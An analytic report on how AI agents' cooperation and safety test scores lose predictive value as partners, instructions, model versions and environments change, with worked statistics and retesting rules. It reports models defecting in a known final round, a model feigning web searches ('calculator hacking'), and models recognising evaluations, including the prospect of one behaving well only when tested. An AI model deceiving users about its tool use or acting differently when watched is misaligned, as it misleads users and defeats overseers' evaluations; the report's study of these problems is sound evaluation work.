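An airline can keep the same negotiating model and still find that an old cooperation score no longer predicts what the model does. The score came from a test with particular partners, payoffs and instructions, and the agent may now work with different ones. An AI agent's deployment environment (its tasks, tools, instructions and incentives) can change around it, just as a ticket agent's job changes when a website takes over the easier calls. Its counterparts, meaning the humans and other AI agents it interacts with, can also change.

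### How new partners can reverse a ranking

Suppose the airline tests two models in a repeated game where each player cooperates or defects in every round. Model A is a conditional cooperator, which means that its cooperation rate depends on what its partner did before. It cooperates 95% of the time after the partner cooperates and 10% of the time after the partner defects. Model B cooperates 70% of the time regardless. If partners cooperate in a share x of rounds, model A's expected cooperation rate is

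.95x + .10(1 − x)

| How often partners cooperate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.5% | 70% |
| 40% | 44% | 70% |

A leads by 16.5 percentage points with the friendlier partners but trails by 26 points with the others. It falls behind when partners cooperate less than about 71% of the time.

Neither model has changed, so s in the four-part equation is still 1. But w has fallen, because a test with friendly partners mostly measures how a model responds to cooperation, and that response matters less when partners often defect.

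The example assumes that partners don't react to the model, but in a real negotiation they usually would. If each partner copies the model's last move, A's partners cooperate as often as A does. A's long-run cooperation rate x then satisfies x = .95x + .10(1 − x), which gives 67%, close to B's 70%.

### Conditional cooperation in 25 models

Affonso measured the same two rates in 25 real models. The table lists six of these models, with forecasts from the formula above for three kinds of partner.

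| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Partners cooperate 90% | Partners cooperate 40% | Partners cooperate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 84% | 40% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 70% | 33% | 10% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 62% | 38% | 23% |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% | 46% | 34% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 15% | 19% | 21% |
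| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Llama 3.3 70B is the only one of the 25 models that cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. None of them resembles the hypothetical model B, since the highest cooperation rate after a defection was 24.1%, by Ministral.

Real rankings therefore change less than the invented example suggests. Across all 25 models, the forecasts for partners who cooperate 90% of the time correlate .93 with those for partners who cooperate 40% of the time. The correlation drops to .64 for partners who cooperate 20% of the time and .27 for those who cooperate 10% of the time. An airline could still use the old scores to choose between suppliers after a considerable change in partners, but not if the new partners were very hostile. The old scores would be much less useful for predicting how often the chosen model will cooperate, because Claude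 Opus 4.6's cooperation rate falls from 84% to 40% even where the ranking holds.

These forecasts use only the partner's last move, which isn't enough to predict a model that keeps retaliating for earlier defections. Suppose one model copies its partner's last move, another stops cooperating for good after a single defection, and both open by cooperating. Over ten rounds with partners who have a 90% chance of cooperating in each round, the first would cooperate 91% of the time on average and the second 65%. Affonso suspects that the Gemini 3 models are closer to the second kind. To find out, a tester would need to see what they do several rounds after an isolated defection.

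Average cooperation rates are even less informative about how a model will treat new partners. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes simulated groups whose overall results could match those of human groups even though the agents responded to their neighbors by different rules.

### A known last round

Affonso told the models that each game would last ten rounds. A player who defects in the last round can't suffer retaliation, and some models took advantage of this.

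| Model | Average, rounds 1–9 | Round 10 | Ten-round average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1% | 56.9% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.1% | 32.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.5% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 1.5% | 53.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of games in the ninth round and in none in the tenth. The sample was 61 games, so its true last-round cooperation rate could be as high as about 5%, but the drop is far too large to be chance. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of such games.

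The length of a relationship therefore affects the forecast. If the airline's dealings with a hotel have no known end, the averages for rounds 1–9 suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 will cooperate about 11 percentage points more often than Gemini 3 Pro. If both sides know they will deal only twice, and the first deal resembles the earlier rounds, the expected gap grows to about 34 points (65% against 31%).

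Claude Sonnet's ten-round average barely changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6, but its last-round rate rose from 32.2% to 58.9%.

Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not work out that they can safely defect in the last round. The difference would matter to an airline, because models that merely overlook the opportunity could start defecting if an instruction mentioned it.

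### One partner or many

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared how often five small open-weight models cooperated over 100 rounds with a fixed partner and with changing partners. Among people in an earlier experiment, cooperation averaged 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. No model showed a drop that large. Gemma's cooperation fell the most, from 93% to 88%, while Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

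When partners changed, the model also lost its record of earlier play with the previous partner and faced an opponent without a memory. Any of these changes could have caused Phi's rise.

Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions. It also earned three points in all 100 rounds, which is possible only if its partner always cooperated too. The experiment therefore does not show whether Qwen would keep cooperating with a partner who defects.

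Stronger models also cooperate less well when partners vary. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games under several sets of rules. It measured average payoffs on a scale from 0% (what everyone earns by defecting) to 100% (what everyone earns by cooperating). Payoffs averaged 59% when models kept the same partner throughout. They fell to 32% when models met a new partner each round and could see that partner's recent record, and to 23% when models could also see the records of the partner's own past partners.

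The ranking of the models also changed. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most of the six models with a fixed partner and the least with changing partners, while Qwen3 30B went from fifth to first. The ranking is based on payoffs, which varied a lot between games and which a model can raise by exploiting others as well as by cooperating. Still, a supplier's good results with fixed partners would be weak grounds for using its model in a market where it mostly deals with strangers.

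### Changed instructions, stakes and rules

Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points, and the newer models almost always defected in single-round games. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cooperated in the first round of all of Affonso's games. The single round and the explicit goal could both have contributed to the difference.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the goal from the effect of the stakes. In their game, six players with 40 units each could pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. The target was 120 units, or 20 per player if shared equally, and if the pool missed it, a disaster might destroy everyone's savings.

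When the risk of disaster was zero, contributing benefited nobody, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 still contributed an average of 20.9 units and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.0. Neutral wording made little difference. When the researchers added an instruction that only the player's own payoff mattered, the averages fell to 0.3 and 1.4. But with the same instruction and a 90% risk of disaster, both models still contributed about 20 units. An instruction's effect can therefore depend on the level of risk, and an airline that checked a new instruction in only one situation could misjudge its effect in another.

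Under the original instructions, four of the five models contributed almost the same amount at every risk level from 10% to 100%, so a score at one level would have predicted the score at another very well. This stability doesn't show that the models understood the stakes. When asked separately, three of the models could usually tell which strategy paid more at a given risk, but they contributed the same amount anyway.

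When these four models played with scripted partners who each contributed a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in what a model contributed, while the level of risk and its interaction with the type of partner explained at most 5%.

New rules can affect AI agents in ways one wouldn't predict from human behavior. Human groups usually contribute more when members can pay to punish those who contribute little. According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the same option lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. The models that punished most also had the largest collapse in contributions.

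A new tool can help in one setting and hurt in another. Lorè and colleagues tested whether small models switched less between cooperation and defection when they could exchange messages. Across 96 combinations of model, game and story, messages made behavior steadier in 71 and less steady in five. All five presented the game as a social or team situation.

### Mixed groups and noise

Sometimes the outcome gets much worse even though the tested model behaves exactly as before. In the disaster game, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target. When a Qwen3 235B player replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

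Qwen3's average contribution did little to predict this failure. In groups made up only of Qwen3 agents, it contributed about 18 units, compared with Gemini's 20. But Qwen3 tended to contribute its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and Gemini's exact equal split left no margin for a shortfall. Huynh and colleagues found that groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which contributed slightly more than necessary, could make up for the same partner's shortfall. An airline that cares about the group's result has to test the whole group, because even a perfect forecast of Gemini's contributions would not have predicted the failure.

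Random errors can do similar damage. Zúñiga Bolívar simulated populations in which strategies that earn more tend to spread. Some runs began with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players, and others began with an aggressive majority. In the noisy versions, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. The table shows the share of runs in which the aggressive type took over when players used strategies that the models wrote from the direct prompt.

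| Starting population | Aggressive share at the start | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no noise | 33% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Balanced, noise | 33% | 24% | 20% | 14% |
| Aggressive majority, no noise | 67% | 12% | 24% | 22% |
| Aggressive majority, noise | 67% | 60% | 61% | 52% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive outcomes rose from 2% in the mildest condition to 60% in the harshest. The aggressive players' starting share also rose, from 33% to 67%, so 60% is less than they would have reached if payoffs made no difference. The effect of noise is clearer within each starting population. Noise added 22 percentage points to aggressive outcomes when the population was balanced and 48 when most players were aggressive.

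Random errors can undermine strategies that retaliate. Two players who copy each other's last move will cooperate forever if both start by cooperating and neither makes an error. If random errors occur at any steady rate, the players retaliate against each other's mistakes and, in the long run, cooperate only half the time.

The balanced, noiseless test also failed to show a difference between models. All three had 2% aggressive outcomes in that test, but with an aggressive majority and no noise, Claude's rate was half of Gemini's. An operator who expects mostly aggressive counterparts should test models against them, because a good result in a less aggressive population can't show which models will cope.

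### When counterparts adapt

The partners can also change in response to the tested model. If many firms use the same model, other agents and their owners will learn how it behaves and adjust, so the partners in the old test will no longer be representative.

Models A and B show how this could happen. Suppose each player earns 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. A partner who always cooperates with A averages 2.85 points per round, and one who always defects averages 1.4. Against B, the same strategies average 2.1 and 3.8. Partners who learn this will cooperate with A and defect against B.

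If the airline had tested both models with partners who cooperated 40% of the time, it would have expected 44% cooperation from A and 70% from B. Once the partners have adapted, A cooperates 95% of the time and B still cooperates 70% of the time. B's score still predicts its behavior accurately, but B now earns the airline nothing in most rounds because the partners exploit its cooperation. A's score is badly out of date, although the change in A's behavior benefits the airline.

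Populations can also change when users switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this, starting with equal shares of their six models. In a public goods game where players could make binding contracts, Qwen3 30B had the second-highest payoff at first and the second-lowest after more successful models had spread. Its behavior stayed the same, but it had fewer of the partners it did well with.

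This pressure can increase or reduce cooperation. In the repeated games that Tewolde and colleagues studied, payoffs rose from 59% to 99% of the cooperative level as successful models spread. In single-round games with no mechanism to support cooperation, payoffs fell from 7% to 2% of that level.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao et al., 2026) examines what happens when users copy each other's instructions as well as their choice of model. Three models wrote strategies under either a "selfish" or a "collective" instruction. In a simulated population of 512 users, those with low payoffs then tended to copy users with higher ones.

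| Game | Users with a collective instruction, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

*Results at the end of the simulation. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.*

In large groups, selfish instructions took over and welfare collapsed. When groups are small, some consist entirely of cooperative users, who do well enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 is less likely to be entirely cooperative. A developer who tested only the collective instruction could have measured it accurately and still have badly misjudged a market in which most users had abandoned it.

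Willis and colleagues compared three current models and included no older ones, so their results are better evidence about large groups than about newer versions, which is what Zúñiga Bolívar cites them for. Their simulation also leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, both of which would slow adaptation in a real market. An operator can use it to see where imitation might lead, but not to estimate how soon a test's partners will be out of date.

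### Changes that old data can handle

An operator doesn't always need a new test when conditions change. If the test recorded behavior separately for each situation, and only the mix of situations has changed, the operator can reweight the old results:

expected cooperation = sum of (new share of each situation × cooperation rate in that situation)

The formula for model A covers a simple case with two situations. An airline that kept only A's overall score of 86.5% couldn't have made the correction, so it should ask testers for the separate rates.

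Reweighting can also make published scores easier to compare. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 32 points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, but Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in 50%. The models' conditional rates imply that the gap would have been about 12 points if both had met partners who cooperated half the time.

Some of the partners reciprocated, so Opus earned part of its friendlier treatment by cooperating. If the airline's hotels also reciprocate, the smaller gap understates the difference between the models, because it leaves out that advantage. Reweighting works best when the model has little influence on how its partners behave.

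It also requires enough data on each situation. Opus's 4.5% cooperation rate after defections comes from 179 rounds, or about eight acts of cooperation. The small number matters little for a forecast about friendly partners, but a forecast about hostile ones would depend mostly on those eight acts.

Reweighting test results cannot help with a situation that the test never included. If the agent never knew which round was last in the test games, the operator has no rate for known last rounds to give more weight to, and needs a new test to measure it. New tests are also needed when deployment introduces a new messaging tool, a new instruction or a partner with an unfamiliar strategy.

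*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which 25 teams built agents for social situations such as haggling and organizing a strike. The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation was designed to use scenarios and partners they hadn't seen. Several participants reported that their agents had scored markedly higher on the practice scenarios.

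Smith and colleagues think this may reflect overfitting, in which a team's changes to its agent help only in the practice scenarios. An airline would run the same risk if it tried fifty versions of its agent's instructions on one cooperation test and kept the best. All the contest's agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small and now old model, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents.

The contest's method is more useful. The organizers placed each agent in groups that were mostly its own copies and in groups where it was in the minority. An airline whose agent will deal mainly with other companies' agents should give more weight to the second kind of test, and repeat it with unfamiliar partners when new agents enter the market.

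## Estimating the rate of decay and deciding when to retest

To decide how often to repeat a test, an airline needs to know how fast the test's validity falls and why. Finding this out requires test scores from several dates and several later measures of the same people's performance, as in the college research described earlier.

### A grid of test dates and outcome dates

Suppose the airline tests the same agents at the start of each of three years and records each year's sales. The table shows two invented cases. In the first, only the agents' verbal reasoning changes, and a score loses 15% of its validity for each year it ages. In the second, the agents do not change, but reasoning matters 15% less to sales each year.

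| What changes | Test taken at start of | Year 1 sales | Year 2 sales | Year 3 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Year 1 | .40 | .34 | .29 |
| | Year 2 | | .40 | .34 |
| | Year 3 | | | .40 |
| Work | Year 1 | .40 | .34 | .29 |
| | Year 2 | | .34 | .29 |
| | Year 3 | | | .29 |

An airline that tested only at hiring would see .40, .34 and .29 in both cases, but the columns differ between them. If the agents have changed, newer scores predict year 3 sales better than older scores do, whereas if the work has changed, scores of every age predict those sales equally badly.

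When both the agents' ranking on verbal reasoning and the work or sales records have changed, the airline can estimate how much validity was lost to each. Suppose year 3 sales correlate .25 with the oldest scores and .32 with the newest. The ratio of these correlations is .78 over two years, or about .88 a year, which estimates how well agents kept their ranking. The validity of fresh scores fell from .40 in year 1 to .32 in year 3, and that drop comes from changes in the work or the sales records.

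These estimates assume that all the tests were equally accurate and that every cell describes the same agents. They also assume that selling well doesn't raise later test scores, an assumption that Dahlke and colleagues avoided.

Less reliable records produce the same grid as a change in the work, so the airline needs to check the records separately. It can total each agent's sales separately for odd-numbered and even-numbered shifts, then correlate the two totals across agents. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full year's record is 2r / (1 + r). A fall in r from .54 to .27 would mean that reliability had dropped from .70 to .43, which alone would lower a validity of .40 to .31. If r holds steady while validity falls, a change in the work is the more likely cause.

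### Two explanations for a better second score

A newer score can also predict better because it contains less error. Peterson and colleagues called this explanation "better ability estimate" when they considered why second scores on the US military's aptitude battery predicted better. Their other explanation, which they called "temporal contiguity", was that recruits' abilities had changed.

To separate the two, they proposed randomly assigning recruits to two groups. One group would repeat the battery two to four weeks after the first test, too soon for abilities to change. The other would repeat it months later, two to four weeks before the Navy measured performance. The Navy would measure both groups' performance at the same point in their careers. The table gives invented validities for the second test when the first has a validity of .40.

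| Explanation | Early retest | Late retest |
|---|---|---|
| Less error in the second score | .42 | .42 |
| Changed abilities | .40 | .42 |
| Both | .42 | .44 |

The short gap between the test and the outcome is deliberate, because people who take a test on the same day as a performance assessment may be tired or anxious for both, which raises the correlation for reasons unrelated to their abilities.

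The drawback is that this requires a large sample. To have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of .01 on a validity of .60, the Navy would need 1,173 recruits, or about 1,570 at the start if a quarter dropped out. Few employers could get a sample that large, though most could ignore a gain of .01. For the aptitude battery, Peterson and colleagues thought the evidence slightly favored less error as the explanation, especially over intervals of less than a year.

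If they are right, an employer can get most of the benefit by giving two versions of the test at hiring and averaging the scores. For a test with a reliability of .80 and a validity of .40, this raises reliability to .89 and validity to .42. The employer would not need to keep retesting employees.

An early retest takes very little effort with an AI agent. If the snapshot and its context are the same on Tuesday as on Monday, any improvement from adding Tuesday's results must come from reduced error. An operator should therefore run the test enough times to get a steady score before interpreting a later change.

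### The grid for an AI agent

An airline can run its old and new AI models in both the old and new deployment environments, as long as the old snapshot remains available. For example, it could measure how often each version of its hotel negotiator keeps to terms it has already offered. It can't run the same comparison with human agents, because it can't give last year's agents this year's callers.

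| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | 90% | 80% |
| New snapshot | 85% | 60% |

The new environment lowers the old model's rate by 10 points, and the new model lowers the rate by 5 points in the old environment. Together they lower it by 30 points, from 90% to 60%, which is twice the sum of the separate changes. An airline that had changed only one thing at a time would have expected 75%.

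*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold (the software around a model) raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum and left another model's score unchanged. A score therefore describes a model together with its scaffold and instructions, and testers should record all three.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a similar design at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers treated these counts as forecasts and compared them with the newer model's behavior after release.

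For GPT-5.4, the researchers also separated the error caused by changes in conversations from the error caused by differences between the replay software and the live service. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period as well as from GPT-5.2's. The change in conversations threw the forecasts off by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category, and the software differences caused the bigger errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

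An operator who wants to hold the environment fixed therefore has to reproduce it closely, which is hardest when an agent uses tools. In a separate test on coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had no extra information, its imitations fooled an automated judge 11.6% of the time. When it had the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

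Replaying single replies suits some agents better than others. The airline can replay individual decisions from its negotiation records but not whole negotiations, because the hotel's next offer depends on what the airline's agent has just said.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) studied the other half of the design, a fixed model given changing work, in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They gave 19 open models tasks from different years, such as classifying patents and answering questions about news articles. Scores on one year's material predicted scores on later material less accurately as the gap grew from one year to eight. The models never changed, so the loss came entirely from the tasks. But they measured performance, and dispositions may not follow the same pattern.

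### Decay curves and half-lives

With enough points from such a grid, an operator can fit a curve to the decline. People often summarize a curve by its half-life, the time it takes validity to fall by half. The table compares two curves that both start at .40 and fall to .36 after one quarter. The first loses 10% of its remaining value every quarter (.40 × .90^q, where q is the number of quarters). The second levels off at .15 (.15 + .25 × .84^q), as it might if the test measured both something stable and something that changes over time.

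| Time since the test | Falls toward zero | Levels off at .15 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | .40 | .40 |
| 3 months | .36 | .36 |
| 1 year | .26 | .27 |
| 2 years | .17 | .21 |
| 3 years | .11 | .18 |
| 5 years | .05 | .16 |
| Half-life | about 20 months | about 28 months |

After five years, the second test is still of some use and the first is nearly useless, but a one-year study could hardly tell their decay curves apart. To have an 80% chance of ruling out one curve when the other is true, the airline would need about 47,000 agents if it measured validity only at one year, but about 640 if it measured at five years. A few late measurements are therefore more useful for telling the curves apart than many early ones. The half-life is also less informative for the second curve, because validity never halves again after reaching .20.

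For AI agents, validity may drop suddenly instead of declining smoothly. Suppose an AI negotiator's test score has a validity of .40 until month 15, when a new model version lowers it to .24. If an analyst assumed a steady percentage loss, the half-life they calculated would depend on when they measured validity.

| Second measurement | Validity | Calculated half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Month 14 | .40 | None, since there is no decline |
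| Month 16 | .24 | 22 months |
| Month 24 | .24 | 33 months |

None of these answers is useful. With the 22-month figure, the operator would expect a validity of .27 at month 12, when it was still .40, and further losses after month 16, when it was steady. The operator would do better to report validity separately for each version. Affonso found large jumps in cooperation between some versions, which makes a sudden drop in validity plausible, although those were changes in scores, not in validity.

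Analysts should compare several decay curves instead of assuming one. Mittal did this for agents' accuracy as tasks got longer, using a criterion that balances fit against complexity. A steady percentage loss fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, accuracy held up until a critical length and then dropped. These curves track task length, not time, so they don't show how validity changes over months.

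No published study seems to have measured how fast an AI disposition score loses validity for later conduct, so any half-life quoted for such a test today would be a guess. Williams and colleagues come closest, but they measured GPT-5.4's conduct only once, between 7 and 21 days after release, and estimating a decay rate requires measurements at several intervals. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests models' conduct under pressure but leaves tracking successive releases and comparing scores with real incidents to future work.

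### What counts as one case

The small number of models is a major obstacle to measuring the rate of decay. If test scores and later conduct correlate .40 across 25 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .01 to .69, so the test could be almost useless or more predictive than nearly any employment test.

Detecting a decline is even harder. Researchers would need about 325 models at each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in validity from .40 to .20, if they tested different models each time. If they followed the same models, and the models' conduct at the two dates correlated .80, they would need about 70.

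A sample of 25 models may provide less information than 25 independent cases would. Affonso's 25 models came from only seven developers, and the developer predicted cooperation better than model size, reasoning ability or generation did. If the models provided only as much information as 10 independent cases, the interval around .40 would widen to between −.31 and .82.

Researchers could instead treat each deployment as a case. One model might work for 200 companies, each with its own instructions, tools and partners. Testing each company's agent in its own configuration could show whether the scores predict which agents will behave worse. However, all 200 agents share the same weights, so they may all change together when the developer replaces the model. They are therefore closer to one case than to 200 for testing whether scores still predict behavior after a new version.

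Situations can also serve as cases, but the correlation then measures something different. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of .91 between forecast and actual misbehavior rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs, one for each of 20 kinds of misbehavior in each of three releases. Much of that correlation arises because some kinds are common in every model and others are rare.

In their figures for nine kinds of disallowed content, forecasts for GPT-5.4 correlate .92 with its actual rates, but without any simulation, the rates GPT-5.2 had shown in use correlate .88 with them. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts did not predict better overall than GPT-5.2's rates. A correlation of .91 therefore supports using the method to predict which problems will be most common, but it is much weaker evidence that a test can predict which of two models will behave better.

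Predicting the direction of change is more demanding. When a rate of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. The simulation's result is encouraging, but the 13 cases come from only three changes of model and may not be independent, since a single change in training could have moved several rates at once.

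When cases fall into groups like this, analysts can calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole developers or releases instead of individual rows. With only three releases, though, they can learn little about the next one from any statistical method.

### Retesting by calendar or after events

Nobody knows the rate of decay, so an operator has to choose a retesting rule without it. Retesting once a year is simple, but it suits gradual change better than sudden change. Suppose the airline's negotiator gets a new model in months 5 and 17. If the airline tests in months 12 and 24, it will rely on a replaced model's score for 14 of the 24 months. Running those two tests when the model is replaced would avoid this.

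The airline should also retest a model that gets new tools, instructions, incentives or partners. A promotion or a new booking system is a comparable change for human employees, but it usually calls for a new validity study more than for new scores. The best time to test a new model is before the switch, while the old one is still running and the airline can compare the two on the same tasks.

Event-based testing fails when nobody notices the event. If hotels start exploiting the negotiator in month 8, the airline in the example wouldn't test again until month 17, whereas an annual test would catch the problem in month 12. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more within one model's time in service than between successive models, although the largest changes came between models. Some of the variation within a model's service may reflect updates to its standing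 instructions, which are also events, but outsiders may never hear about them.

An operator can cover both risks by testing fully after known events and checking a small sample of conduct every month. If the negotiator normally keeps its terms in 90% of deals, a sample of about 85 deals gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. But monthly checks at the usual 5% significance level would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Requiring a second sample to confirm the first cuts this to about 3%, but the operator will then miss some real declines or detect them later.

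Small samples contain too few cases of rare conduct to estimate its rate. At GPT-5.4's actual rate of calculator hacking, an operator would have to examine about 28,000 replies to expect ten cases.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that future systems could detect when scores have become stale instead of updating them at fixed intervals. They don't offer a finished rule, but their results show why one interval won't suit every purpose. On a coding benchmark, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled as the evaluation aged from 1 month to 12. But predicting from only the latest month, instead of averaging all the earlier months, didn't help choose the best model, because much of the error was shared by all the models. An airline that needs its agent to stay above a fixed standard should therefore retest more often than one that only wants to know which supplier is best.

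Under US federal guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), a validity study has no age limit, but employers should consider how it was done and whether the job or labor market has changed. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency that enforces these guidelines has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them.

### Refreshing scores, reweighting predictors or replacing the test

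New scores help only if the people or models have changed. For human employees, how much they help depends on the attribute. Peterson and colleagues estimated the correlation between young adults' true scores one year apart. The last column shows what a validity of .40 would become if nothing else changed.

| Type of test | Correlation over a year | Validity after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability, without time pressure | .95–.98 | .38–.39 |
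| Biographical questionnaire | about .90 | .36 |
| Perceptual and psychomotor ability | .75–.90 | .30–.36 |

The last two rows are based on little evidence, but the difference is large enough to matter. Retesting reasoning after a year would gain the airline at most .02, while retesting typing speed or coordination might gain .10.

If the work has changed, the airline may be able to improve its predictions without retesting anyone, by reweighting the scores it already has. Suppose the validity of its reasoning test has fallen from .40 to .20, the validity of its conscientiousness test has risen from .10 to .25, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. The original weights, four parts reasoning to one part conscientiousness, now give a combined validity of .25. The best new weights give .32. Equal weights also give .32, so an airline with too few agents to estimate the best weights precisely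 could use equal weights instead.

If only the mix of an AI agent's partners has changed, the operator can reweight the old results as described earlier, but a new model version requires new scores.

If the outcome records are sound but fresh scores still predict poorly and reweighting doesn't help, the airline needs a different test. An AI test can need replacing because models learn to recognize it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could get the same good score at every retest. The replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real use, so an operator replacing a test could start by building the new one from records of the agent's own work.
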